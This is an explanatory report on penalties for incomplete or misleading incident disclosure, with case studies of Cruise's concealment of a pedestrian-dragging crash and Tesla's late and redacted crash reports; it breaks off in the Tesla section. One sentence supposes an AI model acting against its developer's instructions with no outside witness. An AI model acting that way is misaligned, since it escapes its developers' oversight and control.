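# What happens to AI developers after incomplete or misleading incident disclosure

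## Who must be told about an incident, and how disclosure falls short

Incident disclosure means telling regulators, affected parties, investors or the public that a system caused harm, suffered a breach or acted outside its limits. Companies that run automated systems or hold large amounts of data do this regularly, mostly because the law requires it. Disclosure is incomplete when it comes late or leaves out facts the recipient needs to judge the incident, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It is misleading when it creates a false impression, either by stating something false or by selecting which true facts to share.

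California's SB 53 now requires frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". Such laws are new, so most of the experience with penalties for poor disclosure comes from older industries: cars and robotaxis, surgical robots, aircraft, and online services that lost their customers' data.

### Four audiences

Regulators usually get the most detail, on short deadlines. For example, since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving driving automation. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company on the agency's list has five calendar days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. The duty applies if the automation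 was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, even if it has not verified the facts. The order defines notice broadly enough to include a news story or a lawsuit.

A company that knows only part of what happened must report that part and update the report when it learns more, so an early report can lawfully have gaps. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, excuses companies from taking any further steps to gather details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also sets a short deadline, giving a company 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach of personal data. An EU proposal would extend that to 96 hours, but the 72-hour limit still applied on 20 August 2026, according to the security firm Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach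 Deadline* (2026).

Affected parties need to be told so that they can protect themselves, for instance by watching a bank account. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 calendar days from discovery to tell residents about a data breach. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) lists the permitted reasons for delay, which include the needs of law enforcement and establishing the breach's scope. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* counts five other states with a 30-day limit and thirty with a looser standard like California's old one, which required notice "without unreasonable delay". The GDPR's article on *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* uses similar words, but requires notice only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

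In US federal law, the duty to tell affected people is more of an inference. In a 2022 blog post, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, argued that a company may violate the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices if it withholds information that would help people limit foreseeable harm. Workplace Privacy Report's *FTC blog: the FTC Act creates a de facto breach disclosure requirement* (2022) advised businesses to plan for that reading, but noted that neither the FTC Act nor its regulations expressly impose a general duty to give notice. The staff based their position largely on complaints the agency had brought, which provide weaker legal support than a statute with a deadline.

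Investors are entitled to material information, meaning information important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. Under rules the US securities regulator adopted in July 2023 (SEC, 2023), a public company must describe a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The four days start when the company itself decides the incident is material, so it has more control over the timing than a carmaker has under the NHTSA order. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains that if facts were missing from the first filing, the company must amend it within four business days of learning them. A company without publicly traded securities generally doesn't have to file an 8-K.

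Investors can also sue, but the law treats silence differently from half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil had not discussed an international rule that would cap sulphur in shipping fuel. Its share price fell 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts. Shareholders argued that the silence was fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), a main basis for private securities suits, because an SEC regulation had required the company to discuss the sulphur cap. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes a statement misleading, even where another regulation required the company to speak. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and a separate statute creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company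 files before it offers shares to the public. Still, the ruling gives a company's lawyers some reason to prefer silence over partial disclosure.

The public is in the weakest position because American law rarely requires a company to announce an incident to everyone. Outsiders often learn about incidents from documents the company wrote for someone else, such as the crash reports that NHTSA posts each month. The law does restrict what a company chooses to say in public. The FTC has accused SpyFone and SkyMed of misleading consumers through public statements about security breaches.

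### Six ways of falling short

One ransomware attack illustrates several disclosure failures. Blackbaud, which sells donor-management software to charities, announced on 16 July 2020 that the attacker had not reached donors' bank details or social security numbers. The SEC (2023) found that within days, Blackbaud's technology and customer relations staff learned that the attacker had taken this information. They did not tell the senior managers responsible for public statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Settles Ransomware Disclosure Charges for $3 Million* (2023) distinguishes between the misstatements that followed.

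- Understated scale: Blackbaud's first announcement described a smaller theft than the one that had taken place.
- Failure to correct: the company left that assurance on its website after its own investigators had found clear evidence against it.
- Omission: its quarterly report in August 2020 left out the theft of the sensitive data. Cruise, a robotaxi operator, later gave officials a partial account of a collision.
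- False statement: the same quarterly report presented the theft of such data as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened.
- Delay: the FTC alleged that CafePress failed to notify consumers of data breaches in time, and that Uber kept one from them for more than a year.
- Redaction: under the NHTSA order a carmaker may ask the agency to keep three fields of a crash report confidential, including the narrative, which describes what happened.

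Unlike the other ways disclosure falls short, redaction is legal. A regulator can receive a complete report while the public version, with its narrative blacked out, is nearly useless to readers.

### When intent matters

A regulator misses the same facts whether a company hides an incident or misplaces the form, so rules meant to keep regulators informed often ignore motive. Under the NHTSA order, companies can face civil penalties for failing to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully", and the order does not mention state of mind. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* let the state suspend a driverless-car permit if the manufacturer had put "incorrect or misleading information" in its application, which can include an honest error.

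Crimes of deception are different because a conviction carries blame and possibly prison. Title 49, §30170 of the U.S. Code, *Criminal Penalties*, allows up to 15 years in prison for falsifying or withholding information in reports to the road safety regulator, but only if a person had the "specific intention of misleading" it about safety defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors must therefore prove what a particular person knew and wanted. Under the section's safe harbour, a person escapes the criminal penalties if they correct the report within a reasonable time and did not know that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident.

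Blackbaud shows why regulators want both kinds of rule. The managers responsible for its quarterly report did not know what other employees knew, so a charge that depended on intent would probably have failed. If managers' ignorance were a complete defence, companies would have a reason to keep them uninformed. The SEC relied instead on provisions that a company can violate through carelessness, and on Blackbaud's lack of disclosure controls, the internal procedures for getting facts to the people who publish them.

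### The kinds of consequence

A company that discloses badly may face several of these at the same time.

- A permit suspension is a regulator's order that stops a company from operating until it meets set conditions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly for misrepresenting safety information, as Auto Dealer Today reported in *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023).
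- A fine, or civil penalty, is a sum the company owes the state without a criminal conviction. The NHTSA order allows up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series, which a hundred reports would reach if each were fifty days late.
- A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's penalty and conditions without a trial. Companies often settle without admitting or denying the findings, as Blackbaud did when it agreed to pay $3 million.
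- A prosecution is a criminal case against the company or against a person who worked there. One possible charge is obstruction of justice, the crime of knowingly hindering an official investigation or proceeding. Companies can sometimes obtain a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the company keeps agreed terms.
- A private lawsuit is a claim for money by customers, injured people or shareholders.
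- A loss of customers or sale value is a market reaction: users leave, or a buyer pays less for the company. It requires no finding that anyone broke the law.
- Stricter rules are new duties that a legislature or regulator imposes on a whole industry, including the companies that had reported honestly. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, which Inside Global Tech summarised, make manufacturers report more data, including certain system failures.

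### Did the penalty change anything?

A penalty can deter the company that received it (specific deterrence) or other companies that saw it (general deterrence). Both effects depend on the odds of discovery as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in repairs, claims and lost business. If the company conceals the incident, it comes out anyway with probability p, and the company then pays D plus a penalty P for the concealment. Concealment costs p × (D + P) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if P is larger than D × (1 − p)/p. The penalty has to exceed D if half of all concealed incidents come to light, and nine times D if only one in ten does.

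Real companies are less calculating than this, and the employee who decides to keep quiet may fear prison or dismissal more than a corporate fine. Still, in this calculation a heavier penalty for the incident itself raises D, which increases the reward for hiding the incident. A penalty meant to improve disclosure therefore has to apply to the concealment.

Researchers could test whether a penalty improved a company's disclosure by comparing the number of days between discovery and notice, and how often the company had to correct its first account, before and after the penalty. But a company in disgrace usually changes its managers, lawyers and products in the same year, which makes the penalty's effect hard to isolate, and some companies stop operating altogether. To test for general deterrence, researchers would compare other companies before and after the penalty, ideally against a group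 that faced the same law but had not heard about the case. Such a group hardly exists when the case was widely reported. A rule change provides a firm date for comparison, but better reporting after that date may come from the new duty and show little about the effect of the penalty that prompted the change.

### Counting reports, and what the counts miss

Counts of reported incidents are easy to find but also easy to misread. If a regulator received 50 reports last year and 80 this year, companies may have become more candid, reporting 80 of 100 incidents instead of 50. Or they may have reported half of all incidents in both years, while the total rose from 100 to 160. It is also possible that neither candour nor the number of incidents changed, and the regulator began to count minor events that it used to ignore.

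NHTSA warns of most of these problems in its own data. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed records may report more crashes than a rival that relies on customer complaints, because it learns of more of them. Makers of partial driver assistance may never learn of some crashes, since private owners generally drive the cars. The agency does not collect mileage, so a large fleet can look worse than a small one that crashes more often per mile. In June 2025 it also added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of automated driving systems, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash when they had nothing to add. Either change could lower the count even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

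Counts of securities filings have the same weakness. In May 2024, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*, a senior SEC official urged companies to use the new item on Form 8-K only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig found that companies increasingly report non-material incidents under a different item. A count of the new item alone would therefore show a decline caused by relabelling. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the EU proposal for a 96-hour deadline would also limit notification to higher-risk incidents. That limit would have a similar effect on privacy statistics.

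No adjustment to the data can recover the incidents that companies hid successfully. Every known concealment failed, through a leak, an investigation or a change of management, so we cannot use the known cases to work out how often concealment succeeds. We therefore have no direct estimate of p, the number on which the deterrence calculation depends. For the same reason, if reports fall after a harsh penalty, we cannot tell whether companies have made their systems safer or become better at hiding incidents.

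In some industries, outside witnesses can reveal incidents that a company doesn't disclose. A road crash can leave a police record and an injured person with a lawyer. Ransomware gangs often name their victims, and the security company BlackFog tracks both disclosed and undisclosed attacks (Harpur, 2026, *The State of Ransomware*), though a victim that pays quickly and says nothing may still go uncounted. When an AI model acts against its developer's instructions on the developer's own computers, there may be no witness outside the company.

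## Cruise: a pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi and a suspended permit

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars crashed at a downtown intersection and dragged a woman along the road. It was Cruise's worst crash, and the company had little chance of keeping it secret because it happened in front of bystanders and nine of the car's own cameras. Yet officials at the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the cars' permits, left a briefing the next day without knowing about the dragging. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

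Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired the day after the suspension. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, so the report provides stronger evidence of what happened inside Cruise than of what officials saw and understood.

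### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At 9:29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the light, and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police later judged that driver most at fault.

Then the Cruise car started moving again with the woman underneath it. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over out of traffic. Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report give a top speed of 7.7 miles per hour. The software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet. The car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the system attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor.

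A contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car came to rest, and took more than 100 photos and videos. The car's full recording, a 45-second video from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees were not notified until 6:28. In the meantime, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out from other data that the car had moved again. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. The movement was discussed at 6:00 in a crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and by senior leaders at 6:45. All of this happened before Cruise first briefed officials.

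Around midday, engineers showed the leadership a chart of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

### What reporters heard

The first news stories left out the Nissan and wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole crash. Correcting them soon took up almost all of the crisis team's attention. Just after midnight, the communications staff drafted a line for reporters: the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They believed it when they wrote it, but they were still giving it out that afternoon, when senior members of the team knew it was false. Several news outlets published versions of it. Staff also showed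 reporters a 21-second clip that left out the drag.

Cruise's leaders had considered a correction at the 6:45 meeting. One participant recalled deciding that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. Another employee said the leaders were leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner". On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked directly about the dragging, and Cruise chose not to respond. Forbes ran the story the next day, citing a local politician. Cruise didn't drop the "complete stop" line until 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected.

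The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. Under American law that is mostly right, but it only defends staying silent, not repeating a statement the company had learned was false.

### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise had a more open plan for officials. Staff would describe the crash, play the full 45-second video and wait for questions, on the theory that "the video speaks for itself". The plan depended on the video playing properly and on officials noticing a movement that staff had not pointed out.

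Both assumptions failed at the NHTSA briefing at 10:30 a.m. In a preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an explanation ready. But he played the video from his home computer over a connection that kept freezing. At least two participants recalled that he paused one showing at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the drag. A lawyer who attended told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the full video. Cruise uploaded it at 1:40 p.m.

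One exchange in the meeting made things worse. While the participants were discussing how first responders had wanted the car kept still, either Wood or an official said that the last thing you would want is to move with a pedestrian underneath. By most accounts, the other agreed. Quinn Emanuel accepted that Wood was probably talking about the rescue, but an official who had not seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had never moved.

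The DMV got much the same presentation at 11:30, from a partly different team. Cruise's chief legal officer was in the room with the DMV's director and later said he hadn't yet heard about the dragging. At about 12:30, the CPUC got a phone call from an employee whose approved talking points omitted the dragging.

At the last briefing of the day, at 3:30 p.m., Wood played the same video to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and again did not point out the drag. This time the connection held, and a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved. Wood replayed the video as many as half a dozen times, and Cruise's staff answered the questions that followed. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video either. One of them compared the car's restart to a "jolt of lightning".

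So people who knew nothing about the dragging could learn of it from the video, provided they could see the video. The silence at the earlier briefings should therefore also have worried Cruise. But the teams never met to compare what each agency had asked, and the leadership disbanded the crisis team that evening.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the version of the agency's Standing General Order in force in October 2023 required a company to report a crash within one calendar day and file an update on the tenth day. A company that learned something materially new in any later month had to update the report again by the 15th of the following month. The form asked for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

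Cruise had a paralegal write its crash report for NHTSA. He said he did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. He sent his draft to two lawyers who did know, and neither suggested adding it. He filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after NHTSA had received the full video. In the ten-day report, on 11 October, he wrote that there were no updates. Some employees later argued that the form covered only the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash". Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

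### The dispute over what the DMV saw

The DMV said that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood had played the full video, though some could not recall whether the officials had been able to see the drag. The other employee's recollection matched the DMV's. The meeting's agenda linked to a different, 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes. They could not tell which file he had played or whether it had run to the end. Wood had apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" just after the meeting, so the explanation of a bad connection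 was not made up later.

On 10 October the DMV asked for complete footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise instead showed it a nine-minute recording from six cameras, which omitted the angles with the clearest view of the impact and the second movement. An official objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. Cruise uploaded the full video later that day. The official's remark doesn't settle whether the DMV had seen the full video on 3 October, because the 12-second clip also had nine panels, according to Luu.

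Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the officials had very likely been unable to see the car drag the pedestrian. City officials who had a clear picture at the afternoon briefing noticed the movement at once, so it's unlikely that a whole group of state officials would have seen it and asked nothing. Some Cruise witnesses suggested that DMV staff had looked away in shock, but that might explain the silence of only one or two of them.

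Cruise never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone. At most, it may have mentioned a "minimal risk condition", a technical term for the safe stop that a driverless car makes when something goes wrong. Even an expert would not have understood from this that a woman was under the car.

A smaller dispute concerned whether Cruise had offered to show the CPUC the video. The Cruise employee who phoned the commission said that he had offered and the analyst had declined. The analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. Another staff member, in a separate declaration to the CPUC, said that Cruise had never proactively offered her the footage either. Internal Cruise messages from 10 October, before any quarrel with the commission, support the employee's account, but he didn't mention the drag on that call either.

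### Mistake or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the same day it was allegedly hiding it from the DMV, and also showed it to three city agencies. A company planning to conceal the dragging would be unlikely to do this, since agencies talk to each other.

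The lawyers also heard second-hand accounts of relief after the DMV briefing. One interviewee recalled a colleague saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel said that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier intent to deceive. That is fair, but if the accounts are accurate, someone realised that the DMV had missed an important fact and did not tell the agency. An omission that begins as an honest mistake can become deliberate when someone notices it and decides not to correct it.

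Cruise and GM, Quinn Emanuel's clients, had an obvious interest in a finding of incompetence rather than fraud. Cruise itself undercut that finding ten months later, in November 2024, when it accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, which Quinn Emanuel had attributed to a paralegal's ignorance and lawyers' misreading of the form. A company that settles may accept wording it would have fought at trial, and no court tested what any individual at Cruise intended. Even so, the Quinn Emanuel report can't be treated as conclusive on intent.

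Luu thought the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned was normal in the technology industry, and that most large technology companies would probably have been less transparent. This is one writer's impression, but if he's right, Cruise differed from its peers mainly in having a regulator that could take its cars off the road.

### The suspension

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, meaning service to the public, on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four clauses of the state's regulations. Two are deployment rules. Section 228.20(b)(6) applies when the department determines that a manufacturer's vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation", and section 228.20(b)(3) applies when the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information about its technology. The other two, from section 227.42, concern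 testing that poses an unreasonable risk to the public or requires an immediate halt.

The DMV treated Cruise's lack of candour as a safety issue. When it applied the "unreasonable risk" clause, it relied on Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, reasoning that the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of a crash has less basis for letting its cars operate, even if they drive well.

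The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but to get its driverless permits back, it had to satisfy the department on a list of points, including the cause of the crash, its software changes, and a detailed explanation of why it had not shared complete and unedited data at the start. The suspension also automatically removed Cruise's CPUC authority to carry passengers in driverless cars.

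### The fines

The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties for withholding a full account for 15 days. The ruling cited the commission's Rule 1.1, which forbids misleading the commission, even unintentionally. It also objected to a Cruise blog post from the day of the suspension, which said the company had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The commission had received the video only on 19 October, in response to a formal request.

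Cruise faced a possible fine of around $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2023). That matches 15 days at $100,000, the top of one of the penalty ranges in the ruling. Cruise offered $75,000. In January 2024 a CPUC judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or 15 days at $7,500 under a different provision, and Cruise raised its offer to that amount. The commission approved the settlement in June. The $112,500 was the maximum only under the provision with the lower daily penalty, though Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the maximum allowable penalty. Cruise also agreed to give the commission reports on its collisions in California.

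San Francisco's transport agency had asked the commission to conduct its own investigation. The commission declined and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The judge reasoned that a settlement would free the staff to oversee Cruise instead of litigating against it. The settlement also meant that the factual basis for Cruise's penalty came mainly from an investigation Cruise had paid for.

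NHTSA's consent order followed on 26 September 2024, with a civil penalty of $1.5 million. NHTSA based the penalty on the Standing General Order, asserting that Cruise knew about the drag when it filed the one-day and ten-day reports and left it out of both. NHTSA did not explain how it set the amount. The first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million, so the penalty may have been close to the maximum NHTSA could have obtained for the two reports.

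The order also set requirements for two years, and NHTSA could add a third year. Cruise had to submit a plan for better crash reporting. Every 90 days, it also had to meet with the agency and report on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add details about what its driving system had done. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the corrections show that Cruise had left necessary details out of other reports too. They are also the clearest sign that enforcement improved its disclosures.

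The criminal case came last. In November 2024, Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which it paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to run a safety compliance programme, cooperate with government investigations and report to prosecutors every year. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it settled partly because Cruise had published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and parted ways with the employees it held responsible. Cruise had already given NHTSA the full video when it submitted the false report, but the office did not count this in the company's favour.

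The three fines total $2,112,500. GM reported an adjusted operating loss of about $2.7 billion at Cruise for 2023, so the fines equalled roughly seven hours of losses at that year's rate.

### Why the robotaxi service ended

The commercial damage was much greater. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems. Vogt left the company. In December Cruise announced that it would cut 24 percent of its workforce, and by January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left. In December 2024 GM said that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, dates the announcement to October 2024. Cruise never regained its driverless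 permits, and GM kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

Cruise would still have had safety and regulatory problems if it had briefed regulators honestly on 3 October and shown them the missing video. It was already in trouble with them before the crash. In August 2023, it had agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet after its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire truck. On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, which covered three other incidents as well as this one. The recall addressed a defect that could have caused another car to drag someone.

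The DMV had also taken a company off the road for a crash alone. In October 2021, a test car from another developer, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV swiftly revoked Pony.ai's permit after the crash came to light, then let the company back on the road by late 2022 with a safety driver. So dragging the pedestrian could probably have led to a suspension by itself, though one other case is weak evidence and we can't tell how long that suspension would have lasted.

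The misleading disclosure had clearer effects on other outcomes. It was the basis for all three fines and for the misrepresentation clause in the suspension, and the people who had handled the briefings lost their jobs over it. It also made reinstatement harder, since Cruise had to explain its conduct as well as repair its software. Cruise described the national pause as a way to rebuild public trust, which both the crash and the company's reporting of it had damaged.

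Money was a separate problem. GM said it left because of the time and resources needed to expand the service in an increasingly competitive market. The long suspension surely made expansion less attractive, because Cruise kept spending while it couldn't carry passengers. But a parent company that was losing billions might have made the same decision a year or two later without any scandal. The disclosure failure probably prolonged the shutdown of a business that already had doubtful safety and very high costs.

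GM withdrew when NHTSA's two years of supervision had barely begun, which also limits what we can learn from the case about specific deterrence. Cruise submitted its corrected reports while it was under investigation and had new managers, and it did not operate long enough afterwards to show whether the improvement would last.

### Reporting by Waymo and Zoox

There is no good evidence that Waymo, owned by Alphabet, or Zoox, owned by Amazon, changed its reporting because of what happened to Cruise, though both had good reason to study the case. No one appears to have compared their crash narratives from before and after October 2023.

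The California State Assembly counted at least 2,024 crash reports to NHTSA from driverless-car companies since 2021, including 927 in the twelve months before June 2026. The recent figure is high, but it is hard to compare with earlier years because NHTSA had changed its reporting thresholds and the fleets had grown enormously. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

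Two years after the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, companies still didn't seem to be routinely and voluntarily telling the agency when a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it. These stoppages had become common. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and left Waymo cars standing in the road. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of such incidents only through social media and news reports. No rule required companies to report them, so the companies weren't breaking the law.

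### California's revised rules

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new regulations for driverless cars that close a gap the Cruise crash had exposed. The old rules required companies to send the DMV crash reports for cars on a testing permit but not for cars on a deployment permit. The car that dragged the woman was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise decided that it did not have to send the DMV a written description of the crash. Companies must now report crashes under either kind of permit, in the format that NHTSA uses, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

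They also have to report stuck vehicles, certain system failures, total mileage and, during testing, hard braking. The mileage figures will let the DMV compare crash rates. In exchange, the DMV dropped its "disengagement" reports, which recorded every time the self-driving system was switched off. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports included many routine and precautionary events and had given the department little insight into safety.

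Until 2026 the California DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate the halving of Cruise's fleet in August 2023. It can now also limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or stop its cars from running in certain weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July 2026 police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

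It is hard to say how much of this is due to Cruise's lack of candour. Some of the changes stem from a 2024 law that the legislature passed after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about driverless cars, and the DMV had been working on the rules since that year. The Assembly's paper links the new sanctions to Cruise's fleet reduction, which came before the crash. At the federal level, NHTSA has meanwhile extended its deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five.

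The DMV's new power to request information about a particular incident, and to act against a company that fails to respond, is probably more useful than the wider duty to file crash reports. When the DMV asked Cruise for the complete nine-camera footage in 2023, it first got a six-camera substitute. The wider reporting duty alone would not have prevented Cruise's incomplete disclosure in October 2023. Cruise already had to give NHTSA a written report and didn't mention dragging the pedestrian, so a copy for the DMV would have had the same omission.

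## Tesla: late crash reports, redacted accounts and missing crash data

Unlike Cruise, which got into trouble over what it told officials about a single crash, Tesla reports thousands of crashes because its customers drive with Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). These systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, about 85 percent of all reports on driver assistance. Lambert attributes some of that share to mileage, since Tesla owners probably use such systems more than anyone else.

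NHTSA suspects that Tesla filed some of these reports months late, but it has announced no finding. Tesla also withholds the descriptions in nearly all its crash reports from the public, which the order allows. Separately, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash, after the victims' lawyers accused it of hiding data. The verdict concerned the car's design and warnings, and the jury made no finding that Tesla had hidden anything.

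### The late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" to examine whether Tesla was complying with the reporting order. The agency had identified numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). For most of these crashes, the order required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis.

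There are two deadlines because NHTSA revised the order in April 2025, extending the limit for serious crashes from one day to five (Carrier Management, 2025). It also added the property-damage threshold for minor driverless-car crashes. These changes made compliance easier, but a report that is months late misses both deadlines.

Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed it. This could be a legal defence, because the reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash. If a fault kept a crash from reaching any Tesla employee, the company could argue that it reported on time once somebody found the record. A batch of old reports could mean that Tesla had just discovered a backlog or that it had known about the crashes and not reported them. Only Tesla's internal records of when it learned of each crash can show which happened.

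On 25 September, NHTSA asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash in 123 suspect reports (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Where Tesla had given its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", the agency asked what each employee involved had done to discover the crash. It also asked for a chronology of system outages since August 2021 and details of any faulty parts that had stopped cars from sending data.

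In the letter, NHTSA also said it had received information alleging that customers told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD switched on, and that Tesla did not report them. It asked Tesla to list every such crash.

On 10 October NHTSA replaced the letter with a revised version and dropped its request for this list. The agency instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data does not support, and why the company had not reported a particular crash that killed four people. Tesla also had to say whether it had finished searching its older data and whether any other source might be incomplete. The new version was easier to answer but relied more on Tesla's own view of which crashes were missing. The deadline moved from 6 to 21 November 2025.

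Tesla's answers are not public. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding, a penalty or the end of the inquiry. If all 123 reports broke the order and each was 41 days late, penalties at the maximum daily rate would reach the ceiling of about $139 million. NHTSA has not established that all 123 broke the order.

NHTSA was firmer with Tesla in an inquiry it began in September 2026 into whether the company had properly certified its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) requires a company officer to swear that the answers are complete, and warns of criminal penalties for falsifying or withholding information. In its letters about late crash reports, the agency did not require a sworn statement and mentioned only civil remedies.

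### Redacted crash descriptions

Tesla marks three parts of its crash reports as "confidential business information": the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was on a road where its system was meant to operate. Lambert found these redactions in virtually all of Tesla's driver-assistance reports, with the narrative redacted in 99.9 percent. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

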